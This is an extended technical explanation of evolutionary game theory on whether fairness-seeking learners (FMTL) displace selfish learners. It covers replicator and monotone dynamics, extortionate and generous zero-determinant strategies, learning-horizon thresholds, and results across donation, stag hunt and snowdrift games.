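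The late stages are also very sensitive to the value of A, which can be estimated from outcome frequencies only to within about 0.01. If A were 0.01 instead of zero, FMTL would reach 99% after about 84 time units instead of 119. If A were −0.01, FMTL would never reach 99%, because the two rules would coexist with FMTL at 98.9%. McAvoy and colleagues report that a_FF is at least as large as a_SF in this game once the horizon is long enough, which excludes coexistence. The estimates used here are too rough to confirm that, but they do show that FMTL would end up with nearly the whole population in either case.

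### Dynamics other than the replicator equation

Players might not copy success in exact proportion to the difference in payoffs, so it matters whether the takeover depends on this particular equation. A dynamic is payoff-monotone if a type that earns more always has a higher growth rate (the proportional change in its share), no matter how much higher. One example is what Traulsen and Hauert call "imitate the better", where players switch to a better rule equally readily whether it earns a little more or a lot more.

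One type strictly dominates another if it earns more in every possible population. FMTL strictly dominates selfish learning when A and B are both positive. A strictly dominated type vanishes under every payoff-monotone dynamic, provided that the dominating type is present at the start. Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, credits the result to Akin for the replicator equation and to Nachbar for payoff-monotone dynamics in general, and gives a short proof. Applied to the two learning rules, it runs as follows:

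1. Let w = ln x − ln(1 − x), which rises without limit as FMTL takes over.
2. The rate of change of w is the difference between the growth rates of FMTL and selfish learning.
3. Since FMTL earns more at every share from 0 to 1, including the endpoints, this difference is always positive. It also varies continuously with x, so it never falls below some fixed number ε > 0.
4. So w increases by at least ε per unit of time. It grows without limit, and the share of selfish learners goes to zero.

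In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell applies the theorem to a similar contest. Two players repeatedly divide 10 units of a good by each demanding 2.5, 5 or 7.5, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. Selfish players care only about their own share, while fair-minded players also dislike inequality. Both learn from their partner's past demands. Torsell simulated 100,000 pairs for each combination of types over 50 rounds. Fair-minded players earned an average total of 234 against their own type and 236 against selfish players. Selfish players averaged 223 against fair-minded players and 228 against their own type. With fair-mindedness in place of FMTL, A is 11 and B is 8, so fair-minded players take over under any payoff-monotone dynamic.

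When the possible demands were 4, 5 and 6, the advantage nearly disappeared. After rounding, fair-minded players earned 223 against each other and every other payoff was 222, so A is 1 and B is 0. The fair-minded type therefore has an advantage only when its partner is also fair-minded, the reverse of the donation game. Under the replicator equation with these values, the fair-minded type would need about 1,005 time units to go from a share of 0.001 to one half, and fewer than 6 more to reach 99%. Because the payoffs are rounded, the true value of B could be slightly below zero, in which case the contest would be bistable and a rare fair-minded type would die out.

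The theorem does not cover cases where A or B is zero, because step 3 fails at one of the endpoints. For two rules, the earlier proof of global stability covers these cases. FMTL still earns strictly more in every mixed population, so its share rises under any continuous payoff-monotone dynamic and cannot settle below 1. With more than two rules, a tie can let the weaker type survive. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) points out that this may happen when a type does worse than another only against a third type that is itself dying out. If no single rule beats selfish learning but a mixture of several does, payoff-monotonicity is too weak to guarantee that selfish learning dies out. *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (Hofbauer and Weibull, 1996) shows that a stricter condition on growth rates, convex monotonicity, is sufficient and essentially necessary.

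Using separate generations instead of continuous growth does not change which of two rules gains share. In Taylor and Jonker's version, FMTL's share is multiplied in each generation by (1 + f_F)/(1 + f̄), which is above 1 whenever FMTL earns more than the average. The speed of change, however, depends heavily on the dynamic. Under "imitate the better", a tiny advantage spreads a rule as fast as a large one, and the last selfish learners in the donation game would disappear at a constant proportional rate.

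The outcome can change if the dynamic favours a rule for being rare or common. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*, prove that a broad class of dynamics fails to eliminate strictly dominated strategies in some games. Mertikopoulos and Viossat trace such failures to an advantage for rare strategies, and show that imitation can also create this advantage. For instance, a player might ask several others which rule they use, then choose among the rules they name, ignoring how many use each. If players also switch without comparing payoffs directly, a dominated strategy can survive even when there are only two strategies. In the donation game, a growth bonus for the rarer rule equivalent to a payoff of just 0.05 would stop FMTL at a share of about 95%, so selfish learning would survive as a minority. A bonus for the more common rule,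 as when players conform to the majority, would have to exceed 0.93 to keep FMTL from invading.

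## Why earning at least as much as the partner does not prevent extinction

In every game that McAvoy and colleagues studied, a selfish learner with an FMTL partner earns on average at least as much as that partner (a_SF ≥ a_FS). Selfish learning can still die out, because a rule spreads in the model when its users earn more than the other rule's users across all their pairs, not only within mixed pairs, and many selfish learners are paired with each other.

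### Comparing the rules against the same partner

FMTL's payoff advantage in a population is an average of A = a_FF − a_SF, its advantage with FMTL partners, and B = a_FS − a_SS, its advantage with selfish partners. The selfish learner's payoff in a mixed pair, a_SF, is therefore compared with a_FF, the payoff another FMTL learner would have earned in its place, and never directly with its partner's payoff, a_FS.

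An invented example shows how far apart the two comparisons can be:

| Payoff to | Partner uses FMTL | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| FMTL | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Selfish learner | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The selfish learner comes out ahead in mixed pairs, by 0.90 to 0.80. But A is 0.05 and B is 0.70, so FMTL earns more at every share and selfish learning disappears:

| Share of FMTL | Mean payoff of FMTL | Mean payoff of selfish learning |
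|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.89 |

When FMTL is rare, selfish learners mostly meet each other and earn 0.10, while the few FMTL learners earn 0.80 against selfish partners. When FMTL is common, nearly everyone has an FMTL partner. A selfish learner then earns 0.90, which is more than its partner's 0.80 but less than the 0.95 that most of the population earns.

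The size of the selfish learner's lead over its partner does not reliably predict whether selfish learning survives. If a_FS falls from 0.80 to 0.50, the lead grows from 0.10 to 0.40, but selfish learning still dies out because A is still 0.05 and B is 0.40. If a_FS stays at 0.80 and a_SF rises to 1.00, the lead is only 0.20, but selfish learners now earn more from an FMTL partner than another FMTL learner would. This makes A −0.05, and selfish learners survive as about 7% of the population.

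Selfish learners could also avoid being displaced by earning more with each other. If a_SS were 0.85 instead of 0.10, B would be −0.05 and FMTL would need more than half the population before it could spread. Wolfe and Plotkin found that selfish gradient learners who all learn at the same rate converge to always-defect, whereas a population with varied learning rates approaches generous tit-for-tat, a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, and earns nearly the best possible payoff. This happens because slow learners keep reciprocating long enough for cooperation to take hold. Learners in that model adapt to the whole population instead of one fixed partner, so the result doesn't give a value for a_SS here, but it suggests that selfish learners don't always have a low a_SS.

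### Doing better against one's own kind

McAvoy and colleagues explain informally that FMTL can be evolutionarily stable even though selfish learners out-earn it in mixed pairs, because FMTL does better against itself than selfish learning does against itself. This condition holds in the invented example, where the two payoffs are 0.95 and 0.10, but it does not guarantee stability in general. In a single round of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, which is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0, yet defectors take over because A and B are both −1. The contest between learning rules has the same form in the donation game when the learning horizon is very short.

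What the explanation lacks is a condition on the mixed pairs. Given that selfish learners earn at least as much as their FMTL partners, FMTL is globally stable exactly when

a_FF ≥ a_SF ≥ a_FS ≥ a_SS,

with a strict inequality at one end or the other. The left-hand inequality says that A is not negative, the right-hand one says the same of B, and the middle one is the selfish learner's lead or tie. A rule that never leads in mixed pairs therefore does need a higher payoff against itself in order to take over, but both mixed payoffs must also fall between the two rules' payoffs against themselves. In the invented example, 0.90 and 0.80 lie between 0.95 and 0.10. In the single-round donation game, 2 and −1 lie outside the range from 0 to 1.

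The condition can also be put in terms of what each pair earns in total. Let J be the joint payoff of a mixed pair and d the selfish learner's lead. Then a_SF = (J + d)/2 and a_FS = (J − d)/2, which gives

A = ½(2a_FF − J − d) and B = ½(J − 2a_SS − d).

FMTL takes over if the selfish learner's lead over its FMTL partner is smaller than two differences in combined payoff: between two FMTL learners and a mixed pair, and between a mixed pair and two selfish learners. In the invented example, the combined payoffs of these three pairs are 1.90, 1.70 and 0.20, so the differences are 0.20 and 1.50, and the lead of 0.10 is smaller than both. In the single-round donation game, the combined payoffs are 2, 1 and 0, so both differences are 1. The defector's lead is 3, so the condition fails.

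### Exploitation, fairness and a guarantee of stability

McAvoy and colleagues classify pairs of learning rules by who earns more in a mixed pair. For two rules K and L and a learning horizon n:

- K **exploits** L if a_KL(n) > a_LK(n).
- K **is fair relative to** L if a_KL(n) = a_LK(n).
- K **is exploited by** L if a_KL(n) < a_LK(n).

These labels describe average payoffs, so two learners in a fair match can still earn different amounts. Every rule is fair relative to itself, by symmetry, yet two selfish learners in a snowdrift game often end with one cooperating and the other defecting, and the defector earns more. The label can also change with the number of learning steps. In the donation game, selfish learners exploit FMTL early in learning, but over long horizons FMTL is fair relative to selfish learning in all the games studied.

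Because the definitions leave out a_KK and a_LL, they cannot settle by themselves which rule survives. One further fact is enough for a partial answer. McAvoy and colleagues prove the following, as their Proposition 4:

**Suppose that K exploits L or is fair relative to L, and that two K learners reach the highest joint payoff the game allows. Then K is either neutral relative to L or evolutionarily stable against it.**

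The proof needs only some bookkeeping with the highest joint payoff, M:

1. Two K learners earn M between them, so by symmetry a_KK = M/2.
2. A mixed pair earns at most M, and L gets no more than half of what the pair earns. Hence a_LK ≤ M/2 = a_KK.
3. If a_LK is below a_KK, a few L learners in a population of K learners earn less than everyone else, so K is evolutionarily stable.
4. If a_LK equals a_KK, L already gets M/2. K gets at least as much as L and the total cannot exceed M, so a_KL is M/2 too.
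5. Two L learners earn at most M/2 each. If they earn less, K does as well as L against K and better against L, which again makes K evolutionarily stable. If they earn exactly M/2, all four payoffs are equal and the rules are neutral.

In the hero game, selection favours neither FMTL nor selfish learning when the horizon is long. The payoffs satisfy S > T > R ≥ P, so a pair does best when exactly one player cooperates. FMTL is fair relative to selfish learning and efficient against itself, but selfish learners are also efficient against each other.

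The guarantee covers only the case where K already fills the population. When step 3 applies, B may still be negative, in which case a few K learners could not invade. The guarantee also does not cover rules that lose in mixed pairs. In the invented example, selfish learners exploit FMTL, but FMTL still takes over from any starting share.

### A rule that exploits selfish learners

Pursuing one's own payoff does not protect a learner from exploitation. To show this, McAvoy and colleagues built a rule under which a learner tries to earn twice as much as its partner. If the learner has at least twice the partner's payoff, it tries to raise the joint payoff. Otherwise, it tries to move closer to the two-to-one ratio. (The published rule minimizes π_X − 2π_Y, which makes sense only if it means the absolute value of that difference.) Over 100,000 runs against selfish learners in the donation game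 with b = 2 and c = 1, learners using this rule earned a mean of 1.1788 and their partners 0.5894.

The exploiter earns exactly twice as much as the selfish learner, and both earn close to the most that this ratio allows. The maximum is 1.2 for the exploiter and 0.6 for the selfish learner, which they reach only if the selfish learner cooperates in every round and the exploiter in 80% of them. The selfish learner accepts the smaller share because 0.59 is far better than the 0 it would get by defecting against a partner who then defects too.

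These two payoffs do not determine whether the exploiting rule, E, would replace selfish learning. That also depends on a_SS and a_EE. Two selfish learners earn about 0.06 each in this game, so against a selfish partner E earns about 1.12 more than a selfish learner would, and it can invade. Against another exploiter, E's advantage is a_EE − 0.5894, but McAvoy and colleagues do not report a_EE. If two exploiters earn more than 0.59 each, E takes over. If they earn less, selfish learners survive alongside it. Selfish learners would make up about a third of the population if two exploiters earned nothing.

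There is reason to expect two E learners to earn little against each other, because two players cannot each earn twice as much as the other unless both earn zero. At zero, however, both would switch to raising the joint payoff, just as FMTL learners do at mutual defection, so a simulation would be needed to find out where they end up. Determining whether E could displace FMTL would also require the payoffs of E and FMTL against each other.

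### How extortionate strategies fare in a population

Fixed strategies with the same aim are much better understood. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, which are memory-one strategies that force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs whatever the partner does. The extortionate ones guarantee their user a surplus over P that is χ times the partner's, with χ above 1. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, the strategy (0.8, 0, 0.8, 0) is extortionate with χ = 2. It cooperates 80% of the time after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. The partner does best by always cooperating, and then earns 0.6 while the extortionate player earns 1.2.

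An extortioner never earns less than its partner, so it can lose ground in a population only through the other payoffs in the matrix. Extortioners do badly against each other. When two meet, each reciprocates the other's cooperation only four times in five and never restarts cooperation once it has stopped, so cooperation dies out and both earn 0 in the long run.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, set extortioners against four well-known strategies. One of them, win-stay, lose-shift, or (1, 0, 0, 1), cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round. For the extortioner above, the long-run payoffs and the outcomes in a large population are:

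| Rival strategy | Extortioner against rival | Rival against extortioner | Rival against itself | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neutral |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 0 | 1 | Tit-for-tat takes over |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.43 | 0.21 | 1 | Win-stay, lose-shift takes over |
| Always-cooperate | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1 | Coexistence, with 25% extortioners |

An extortioner earns twice as much as its partner in every pairing with a win-stay, lose-shift player, but extortioners still go extinct because win-stay, lose-shift players earn more than extortioners do against either type of partner. Against a win-stay, lose-shift player, another such player earns 1 and an extortioner earns 0.43, while against an extortioner, a win-stay, lose-shift player earns 0.21 and another extortioner earns nothing. Extortioners persist only in a population with unconditional cooperators, where they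 are limited to a quarter of the population.

Extortion can still help cooperation evolve. A lone player of win-stay, lose-shift earns −0.5 among constant defectors, who earn 0, so it cannot invade them. Extortioners earn the same as defectors in such a population and can become common by chance, after which win-stay, lose-shift can displace them. In simulations of finite populations with occasional mutation, Hilbe and colleagues found that extortioners helped cooperation evolve in this way but never became the most abundant strategy.

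The same study shows that extortion can succeed when extortioners never meet each other, as when hosts play only against symbionts. Hosts that evolved more slowly than their symbionts came to extort them, and took more than 90% of the surplus on average in one set of simulations. The slower pace mattered because a host that adapts quickly tends to defect outright against the cooperators it has produced. Very small populations are another exception, because there a player again gains a selective advantage by earning more than its own partner.

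Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, reached a similar result for an equalizer, which fixes the partner's payoff instead of the ratio. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, their strategy (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01) fixes every partner's payoff at 2. Against win-stay, lose-shift it earns about 2.45, more than its partner. But two equalizers earn only 2 each when they meet, while two players of win-stay, lose-shift earn 3 each. Under the replicator equation, the equalizer went extinct from every starting share they tried, between 10% and 90%, and simulations with 1,024 players gave similar results.

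The equalizer did beat one cooperative strategy, contrary to the informal explanation based on payoffs against one's own kind. The rival, a forgiving strategy that Adami and Hintze call the general cooperator, earns 2.11 against itself, while the equalizer earns 2 against itself. But the equalizer earns 2.125 against a general cooperator, 0.015 more than another general cooperator would, and the two strategies do equally well against the equalizer. The equalizer therefore takes over. When strategies could mutate, however, populations that began with the equalizer evolved into general cooperators.

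Generous zero-determinant strategies are the mirror image of extortion, and they resemble FMTL in that they never earn more than their partner. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, define them by how the players share any shortfall from the payoff for mutual cooperation, with the generous player bearing the larger part. Suppose the partner's shortfall is 60% of the generous player's, and the partner is the extortioner with χ = 2. If the generous player earns g and the extortioner earns e in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, then

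e = 2g and 1 − e = 0.6(1 − g),

so g is about 0.29 and e about 0.57. Two generous players earn 1 each and two extortioners earn 0. With generosity in place of FMTL, A is 0.43 and B is 0.29, so the strategy that earns half as much in every mixed pair takes over. The particular numbers do not matter. Any generous strategy of this kind holds an extortioner below 1 and itself earns more than 0, which makes both A and B positive.

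In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, too, populations of 100 players that started with extortion moved to generosity when they could evolve any zero-determinant strategy. When they could evolve any memory-one strategy, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance. To be robust in a large population, a generous strategy had to keep the player's own shortfall below twice the partner's. In an experiment with human partners, extortionate programs earned more than every opponent but less than generous programs did (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014, *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*).

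A strategy can earn at least as much as its partner in a match and also cooperate with its own kind. Adami and Hintze considered strategies that recognize their own kind by a tag. One of them earns 3 by cooperating with its copies and 2 by defecting against a tagged equalizer, which gets only 0.75 from it. This strategy meets both conditions of Proposition 4 and is evolutionarily stable. However, the tagged equalizer also earns 3 from its own copies, so the contest is bistable, and the defecting strategy has to start with more than 4/13 of the population, about 31%, to win.

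A strategy can also combine the two properties without recognition by tag. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call a strategy a "partner" if it is generous and achieves mutual cooperation, and a "rival" if it never lets the other player come out ahead. Their exhaustive search found strategies that are both. When mutual cooperation is the efficient outcome, the argument behind Proposition 4 applies to such a strategy against every opponent, so no opponent can have a selective advantage when it first appears in a large population using that strategy.

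## The learning horizon

The payoffs of FMTL and selfish learners change as pairs learn. Both rules earn the same at the start because all players draw their first strategies from the same distribution. This distribution favours neither cooperation nor defection, so players initially cooperate in half of all rounds on average, which earns them 0.5 in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. After long learning, two selfish learners average about 0.06 each, while the members of a pair with an FMTL learner average about 0.99. FMTL learners give up payoff early on to reach this higher average, so which rule spreads depends on how long pairs learn before the model compares their payoffs.

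### What n counts

The learning horizon n is the number of learning steps after which the model takes its payoffs. McAvoy and colleagues define a_FS(n), for example, as the expected payoff of an FMTL learner against a selfish partner once the players have had n opportunities to revise. If pₙ and qₙ are the strategies that the two players hold at that point, then

a_FS(n) = the average of π_X(pₙ, qₙ) over many simulated pairs.

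Only the payoff at step n counts. A learner that earned −0.1 at each of the first 59 steps and 1 at the 60th would have a payoff of 1 at n = 60.

Each of these payoffs is already an average over a whole repeated game. The continuation probability λ discounts the rounds of that game, not the learning steps. McAvoy and colleagues call players with a small n impatient, a word game theorists often use for players with a low λ. When λ is low, reciprocity does not raise a player's payoff, because the game will probably end before the partner can return a favour. A pair with a small n has not had time to learn reciprocity, even though it may yield very high payoffs.

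A single learning step also changes little. In the published illustration of an escape from mutual defection, one randomly chosen player revises at each step, so 60 steps give each player about 30 chances to change, and each change moves a probability by at most 0.1. Smaller changes would slow learning and so raise any threshold measured in steps. McAvoy and colleagues found no size of change that reversed the ranking of the two rules, but their thresholds apply only to the size they used.

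### Two thresholds in the donation game

With b = 2 and c = 1, McAvoy and colleagues found that the contest between the rules changes twice as n grows:

| Learning steps | A = a_FF − a_SF | B = a_FS − a_SS | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Negative | Negative | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 | Positive | Negative | Bistable |
| More than about 60 | Positive or zero | Positive | FMTL takes over |

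A simple case shows why both differences start out negative. Suppose two players each cooperate half the time, whatever the other does, and earn 0.5. A selfish learner will accept a change that cuts its cooperation rate by ten percentage points, because this raises its payoff to 0.6. An FMTL learner tries to raise the joint payoff when the two players' payoffs are equal, as they are here. It will accept a change that raises its cooperation rate by ten points, even though this lowers its own payoff to 0.4. After one accepted change, the FMTL learner earns 0.2 less than a selfish learner would, and the partner's learning rule has made no difference yet.

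Most random pairs start with unequal payoffs, in which case the FMTL learner usually applies the fairness test. If it is behind, it can narrow the gap by cooperating less, which also raises its own payoff, so it behaves much like a selfish learner. If it is ahead, it narrows the gap by cooperating more, whereas a selfish learner would try to extend its lead. The early sacrifice therefore comes from pairs where the FMTL learner is level or ahead.

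In this first phase, the game between the two learning rules is a prisoner's dilemma. Two FMTL learners already earn more than two selfish learners, but against either kind of partner, a selfish learner earns more than an FMTL learner would.

A turns positive first, probably because an FMTL learner soon begins to withhold cooperation when a selfish partner earns increasingly more than it does. Each withheld act lowers the selfish learner's payoff by 2, while two FMTL learners keep raising their joint payoff. From about step 20, an FMTL population can resist a few selfish learners, even though those learners still earn more than their partners.

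B takes longer to turn positive because it depends on a selfish partner changing its strategy. The FMTL learner first has to reach a strategy that rewards cooperation, and its partner then needs more steps to respond. Meanwhile, the payoffs of selfish pairs fall. When two selfish learners both cut their cooperation by ten percentage points, each saves 0.1 by cooperating less but loses 0.2 because its partner does the same. By about step 60, B is positive and a rare FMTL learner can invade.

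Between the two thresholds, the starting share that FMTL needs to spread falls from close to 1, just after A turns positive, to close to 0, just before B does. In a population that starts with 10% FMTL learners, FMTL would therefore start to spread somewhat before step 60, whereas a lone FMTL learner in a very large population can spread only once B is positive.

Sixty steps is early in learning, since the stopping rule for the long-run simulations requires 10,000 steps without a change. Just past the second threshold, B is barely above zero and FMTL spreads slowly. If B were 0.01, a rare FMTL type would need about 230 time units to multiply its share by ten, compared with 2.5 when B is 0.93. McAvoy and colleagues suggest that their results for completed learning also hold at much shorter horizons. They are right about which rule wins, but how fast it spreads depends on how far B has risen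 by the chosen horizon.

### If payoffs along the way count

In the model, payoffs before step n have no effect on a rule's success, so early losses don't hurt FMTL once the horizon is long enough. Real learners also depend on the payoffs they receive while learning. As an invented example, suppose B is −0.2 for the first 60 steps and 0.9 afterwards. With end-of-learning payoffs, FMTL can invade as soon as n exceeds 60. If a rule's success depends instead on its average payoff over all steps so far, FMTL first has to recover a loss of 60 × 0.2 = 12. At 0.9 per step that takes a little over 13 steps, so the running average turns positive after about 74 steps.

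The delay is only 14 steps because the toy gain arrives all at once. If B rose from zero by 0.005 per step after step 60, the running average would not turn positive until step 129.

Discounting is harder on FMTL because it shrinks the later gains most. Let each learning step count δ times as much as the one before. With the original toy numbers, the discounted total is positive if

0.9 × δ⁶⁰ > 0.2 × (1 − δ⁶⁰),

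which requires δ⁶⁰ to exceed 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. The discount factor δ must therefore exceed about 0.972.

The same threshold applies if δ is the chance that a pair stays together for another step. The sign of B is the same whether players collect payoffs throughout or only when the pair breaks up. At δ = 0.972 the average pair lasts about 36 steps, well short of 60. FMTL still breaks even because 18% of pairs last longer than 60 steps, and a gain of 0.9 in those pairs offsets a loss of 0.2 in the other 82%. A population whose partnerships vary in length can therefore favour FMTL even if it would not when every partnership lasted the average number of steps.

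A must meet the same condition before FMTL can take over completely, but once mixed pairs cooperate fully, there is little later gain to offset the early loss. For example, if the early loss in A exceeded the later gain by a total of 2, A would average −0.002 over 1,000 steps. With the toy values of B, selfish learners would then survive, but only as about 0.2% of the population.

Over a long enough period, the early loss hardly matters. The toy loss of 12 averages 0.0012 per step over 10,000 steps. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, judge learners by their average payoff over a very long learning process. Their players never stop switching strategies, so there is no final outcome to measure. FMTL pairs in the donation game do settle down, so their average payoff over a very long period is nearly the same as their payoff at the end of learning.

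In the early 1980s Calvin Harley and John Maynard Smith argued that evolution should favour only learning rules that lead to evolutionarily stable strategies. O'Connor (2015), in *Evolving to Generalize*, objects that they counted only the payoffs of the strategies learners finally reach. Biologists usually explain learning as an adaptation to variable environments, where an animal may spend much of its time relearning. Payoffs during learning should then matter, and selection should favour rules that work quickly.

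O'Connor tests this with a rule that applies what worked in one situation to similar ones. The rule learns faster than one that treats every situation separately, but it never reaches the best strategy. In her models, it can evolve only if short-term payoffs count. FMTL, by contrast, starts poorly but ends better, so counting short-term payoffs would work against it.

A player can still succeed by influencing its partners when every payoff counts. In *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) measure fitness as the average payoff per round over 100 or 400 rounds of play in a stable group. In one of their examples, five players choose between two actions, and each earns the number of others who chose differently. If everyone chooses at random, the average payoff is 2. If one player always takes the same action, the other four learn to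 take the opposite action two-thirds of the time, and the consistent player then earns an average of 8/3. In simulations of a similar game with groups of ten, consistent players also earned more when the model counted all rounds, including those in which the others were still learning.

Like FMTL learners, these players benefit from changing what others learn, but they have no early loss to recover. While the others still choose at random, both actions give the same average payoff, so these players lose nothing by acting consistently. An FMTL learner loses payoff before it has any influence on the others. Its success under accumulated payoffs therefore depends on how large and how long that early loss is compared with the time left afterwards. The bargaining contest between fair-minded and selfish players, in which Torsell adds up the payoffs from all 50 rounds, is closer to this stricter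 test.

### What sets the horizon

For animals, a lifetime puts an upper limit on n. In *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules*, Dridi and Lehmann (2013) treat learning rules as the source of an animal's flexible behaviour within its lifespan. The relevant period will often be shorter, because FMTL needs time with one particular partner. McNamara and colleagues give the example of a winter flock of birds, whose members may face the same choice many times a day for many days. That could be long enough for two learners to adjust to each other. If partners change every few encounters, even a long-lived animal has to start learning again each time.

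Early deaths shorten the horizon further. O'Connor cites death rates among young birds as evidence that learning speed matters. An animal that starves during the first 60 steps never collects the later gain, so even a small early loss could be decisive where food is scarce.

When learning rules spread by imitation, the horizon depends on how often people reconsider their way of learning and what they compare when they do. Someone who compares this week's earnings uses something like the end-of-learning payoff, while someone who compares savings uses an accumulated payoff. Modellers must also choose which payoffs players compare, whether the players copy learning rules or strategies. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, players compare their payoff with a role model's before deciding whether to copy the role model's strategy, and the model uses different payoffs for this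 comparison than earlier work did.

### When selection is as fast as learning

McAvoy and colleagues conclude that selfish learning wins if learning rules change about as fast as strategies, but becomes unstable in many games if rules change more slowly. The thresholds explain why. Suppose players reconsider their learning rule every ten learning steps. They then compare payoffs from the phase in which A and B are both negative, when FMTL learners have given up payoff and gained nothing in return yet. Players therefore switch to the selfish rule, and few mixed pairs last long enough for the selfish partner to start cooperating.

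A short horizon only roughly approximates fast selection, though. The rule payoffs assume that every pair starts from random strategies and that both players keep their rules for all n steps. Players who switched rules midway would presumably keep their current strategies and partners. An FMTL learner that had already brought about full cooperation could then turn selfish without immediately lowering its payoff. It would keep cooperating if its partner's strategy punished defection, and exploit the partner otherwise. Anyone comparing payoffs at that moment would see a selfish learner earning 1 or more because of cooperation that FMTL had produced. Fast switching could therefore favour the selfish rule for a reason that the four rule payoffs leave out.

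At the other extreme, economists' models of how preferences evolve usually let strategies reach equilibrium before preferences change at all, as McAvoy and colleagues note. Couto and colleagues also separate the two timescales, contrasting their approach with earlier simulations in which strategies and the amount of noise in learning evolve at the same rate. Individuals in those simulations have no lasting differences in how they learn, so the simulations cannot show whether one kind of learner outperforms another over time.

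### Evidence that could pin it down

The donation game does not determine the horizon n, which McAvoy and colleagues treat as a fixed parameter. The result that FMTL displaces selfish learning holds only if the true horizon exceeds the second threshold. Checking this for a real population would require knowing how often individuals revise their strategies, how long they stay with the same partner, how often they change their learning rule, and whether they judge that rule by recent or total payoffs.

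The human experiment that McAvoy and colleagues reanalyse provides little evidence on this. Participants played 60 rounds against a computer program, and many became more cooperative when the program was generous, so people evidently do not need a 1,000-round game for each revision. But the accompanying simulations give each learner 100 chances to revise, so they do not establish how many learning steps correspond to one round. Because the program's strategy was fixed, the experiment also omits the slowest part of the process, which is waiting for a selfish partner to respond.

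A more direct test would place people in lasting pairs, have each choose a program to revise their strategy, and let them change programs at set intervals. Suppose the programs used the two rules as simulated, with random starting strategies, and participants saw only the payoffs from the latest step. Based on the thresholds, participants who can switch after 10 learning steps should move to the selfish program, and those who can switch only after 200 should move to FMTL. After 40 steps, the result should depend on how many chose FMTL at the start. Showing participants their total earnings instead would reveal how much longer FMTL needs when its early losses count.

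## Results for prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and snowdrift games

In the donation game, every extra act of cooperation adds to the joint payoff, and a pair does best by making the same move in every round. Other games lack one or both of these features. A pair averages (S + T)/2 per player whether the two take turns cooperating or only one of them ever cooperates. How this alternation payoff compares with R and P largely determines what FMTL can achieve:

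- **Between P and R:** one-sided cooperation is better for the pair than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation.
- **Below P:** a pair is worse off with one cooperator than with none.
- **Above R:** a pair does best when exactly one player cooperates.

A stag hunt's alternation payoff can never exceed R, and a snowdrift game's can never fall below P. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues list the payoffs of their eight games in their simulation code. The table adds the share of runs that ended at or near the efficient outcome, and the result of the contest between the two rules at long learning horizons:

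| Game | R, S, T, P | Alternation payoff | Efficient runs, two selfish learners | Efficient runs, FMTL and selfish | Long-horizon result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Between P and R* | | | | | |
| Donation game | 1, −1, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 6% | over 99% | FMTL takes over |
| Stag hunt, R = 5 | 5, 1, 4, 2 | 2.5 | 63% | 90% | FMTL takes over |
| Snowdrift, T = 4 | 3, 0, 4, −1 | 2 | 25% | 98% | FMTL takes over |
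| *Below P* | | | | | |
| Prisoner's dilemma, P = 3 | 4, 0, 5, 3 | 2.5 | 3% | 20% | FMTL takes over |
| Stag hunt, R = 4 | 4, 0, 3, 2 | 1.5 | 38% | 60% | FMTL takes over |
| *Above R* | | | | | |
| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 9 | 3, −1, 9, 0 | 4 | 5% | over 99% | FMTL takes over |
| Snowdrift, T = 9 | 3, 0, 9, −1 | 4.5 | over 99% | over 99% | Nearly neutral |
| Hero game | 1, 3, 2, 0 | 2.5 | over 99% | over 99% | Nearly neutral |

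FMTL takes over in the six games where pairs of selfish learners often earn less than they could. In the other two, selfish pairs already earn the highest possible joint payoff.

These figures are for FMTL with its tolerance for inequality, σ, tuned to each game. McAvoy and colleagues tried a hundred values from 0.01 to 1.00, with 1,000 runs each, and kept the one that gave an FMTL learner the highest average payoff against a selfish partner. Where the payoffs were comparable, they chose the value with the shortest running time. They chose 0.01 for the stag hunt with R = 5, 0.1 for the donation game, the snowdrift game with T = 4 and the hero game, and 1 for the rest. A player who used the same σ in every game might do worse than the table shows.

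### When one learner can leave mutual defection

An FMTL learner at mutual defection judges every change by joint payoff, so whether it can get away depends on the alternation payoff. McAvoy and colleagues prove the following as part of their Proposition 3, for any game in which R exceeds P:

**If both players defect in every round, a learner seeking a higher joint payoff can be stuck there only if (S + T)/2 is at most P.**

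The proof supposes that (S + T)/2 is greater than P and finds a change that the learner will accept:

1. While both players defect, their joint payoff per round is 2P.
2. Let the learner raise p_DD, its chance of cooperating after mutual defection, from 0 to some small positive number. It now cooperates in some rounds.
3. The new joint payoff is a weighted average of 2R, S + T and 2P. The weights are the shares of play in which both players, one player or neither player cooperates, and at least one of the first two weights is positive.
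4. Both 2R and S + T are greater than 2P, so the average is too, and the learner accepts the change.

This argument holds for any partner strategy. The partner's strategy affects how the weight is divided between 2R and S + T, but any weight on either raises the joint payoff.

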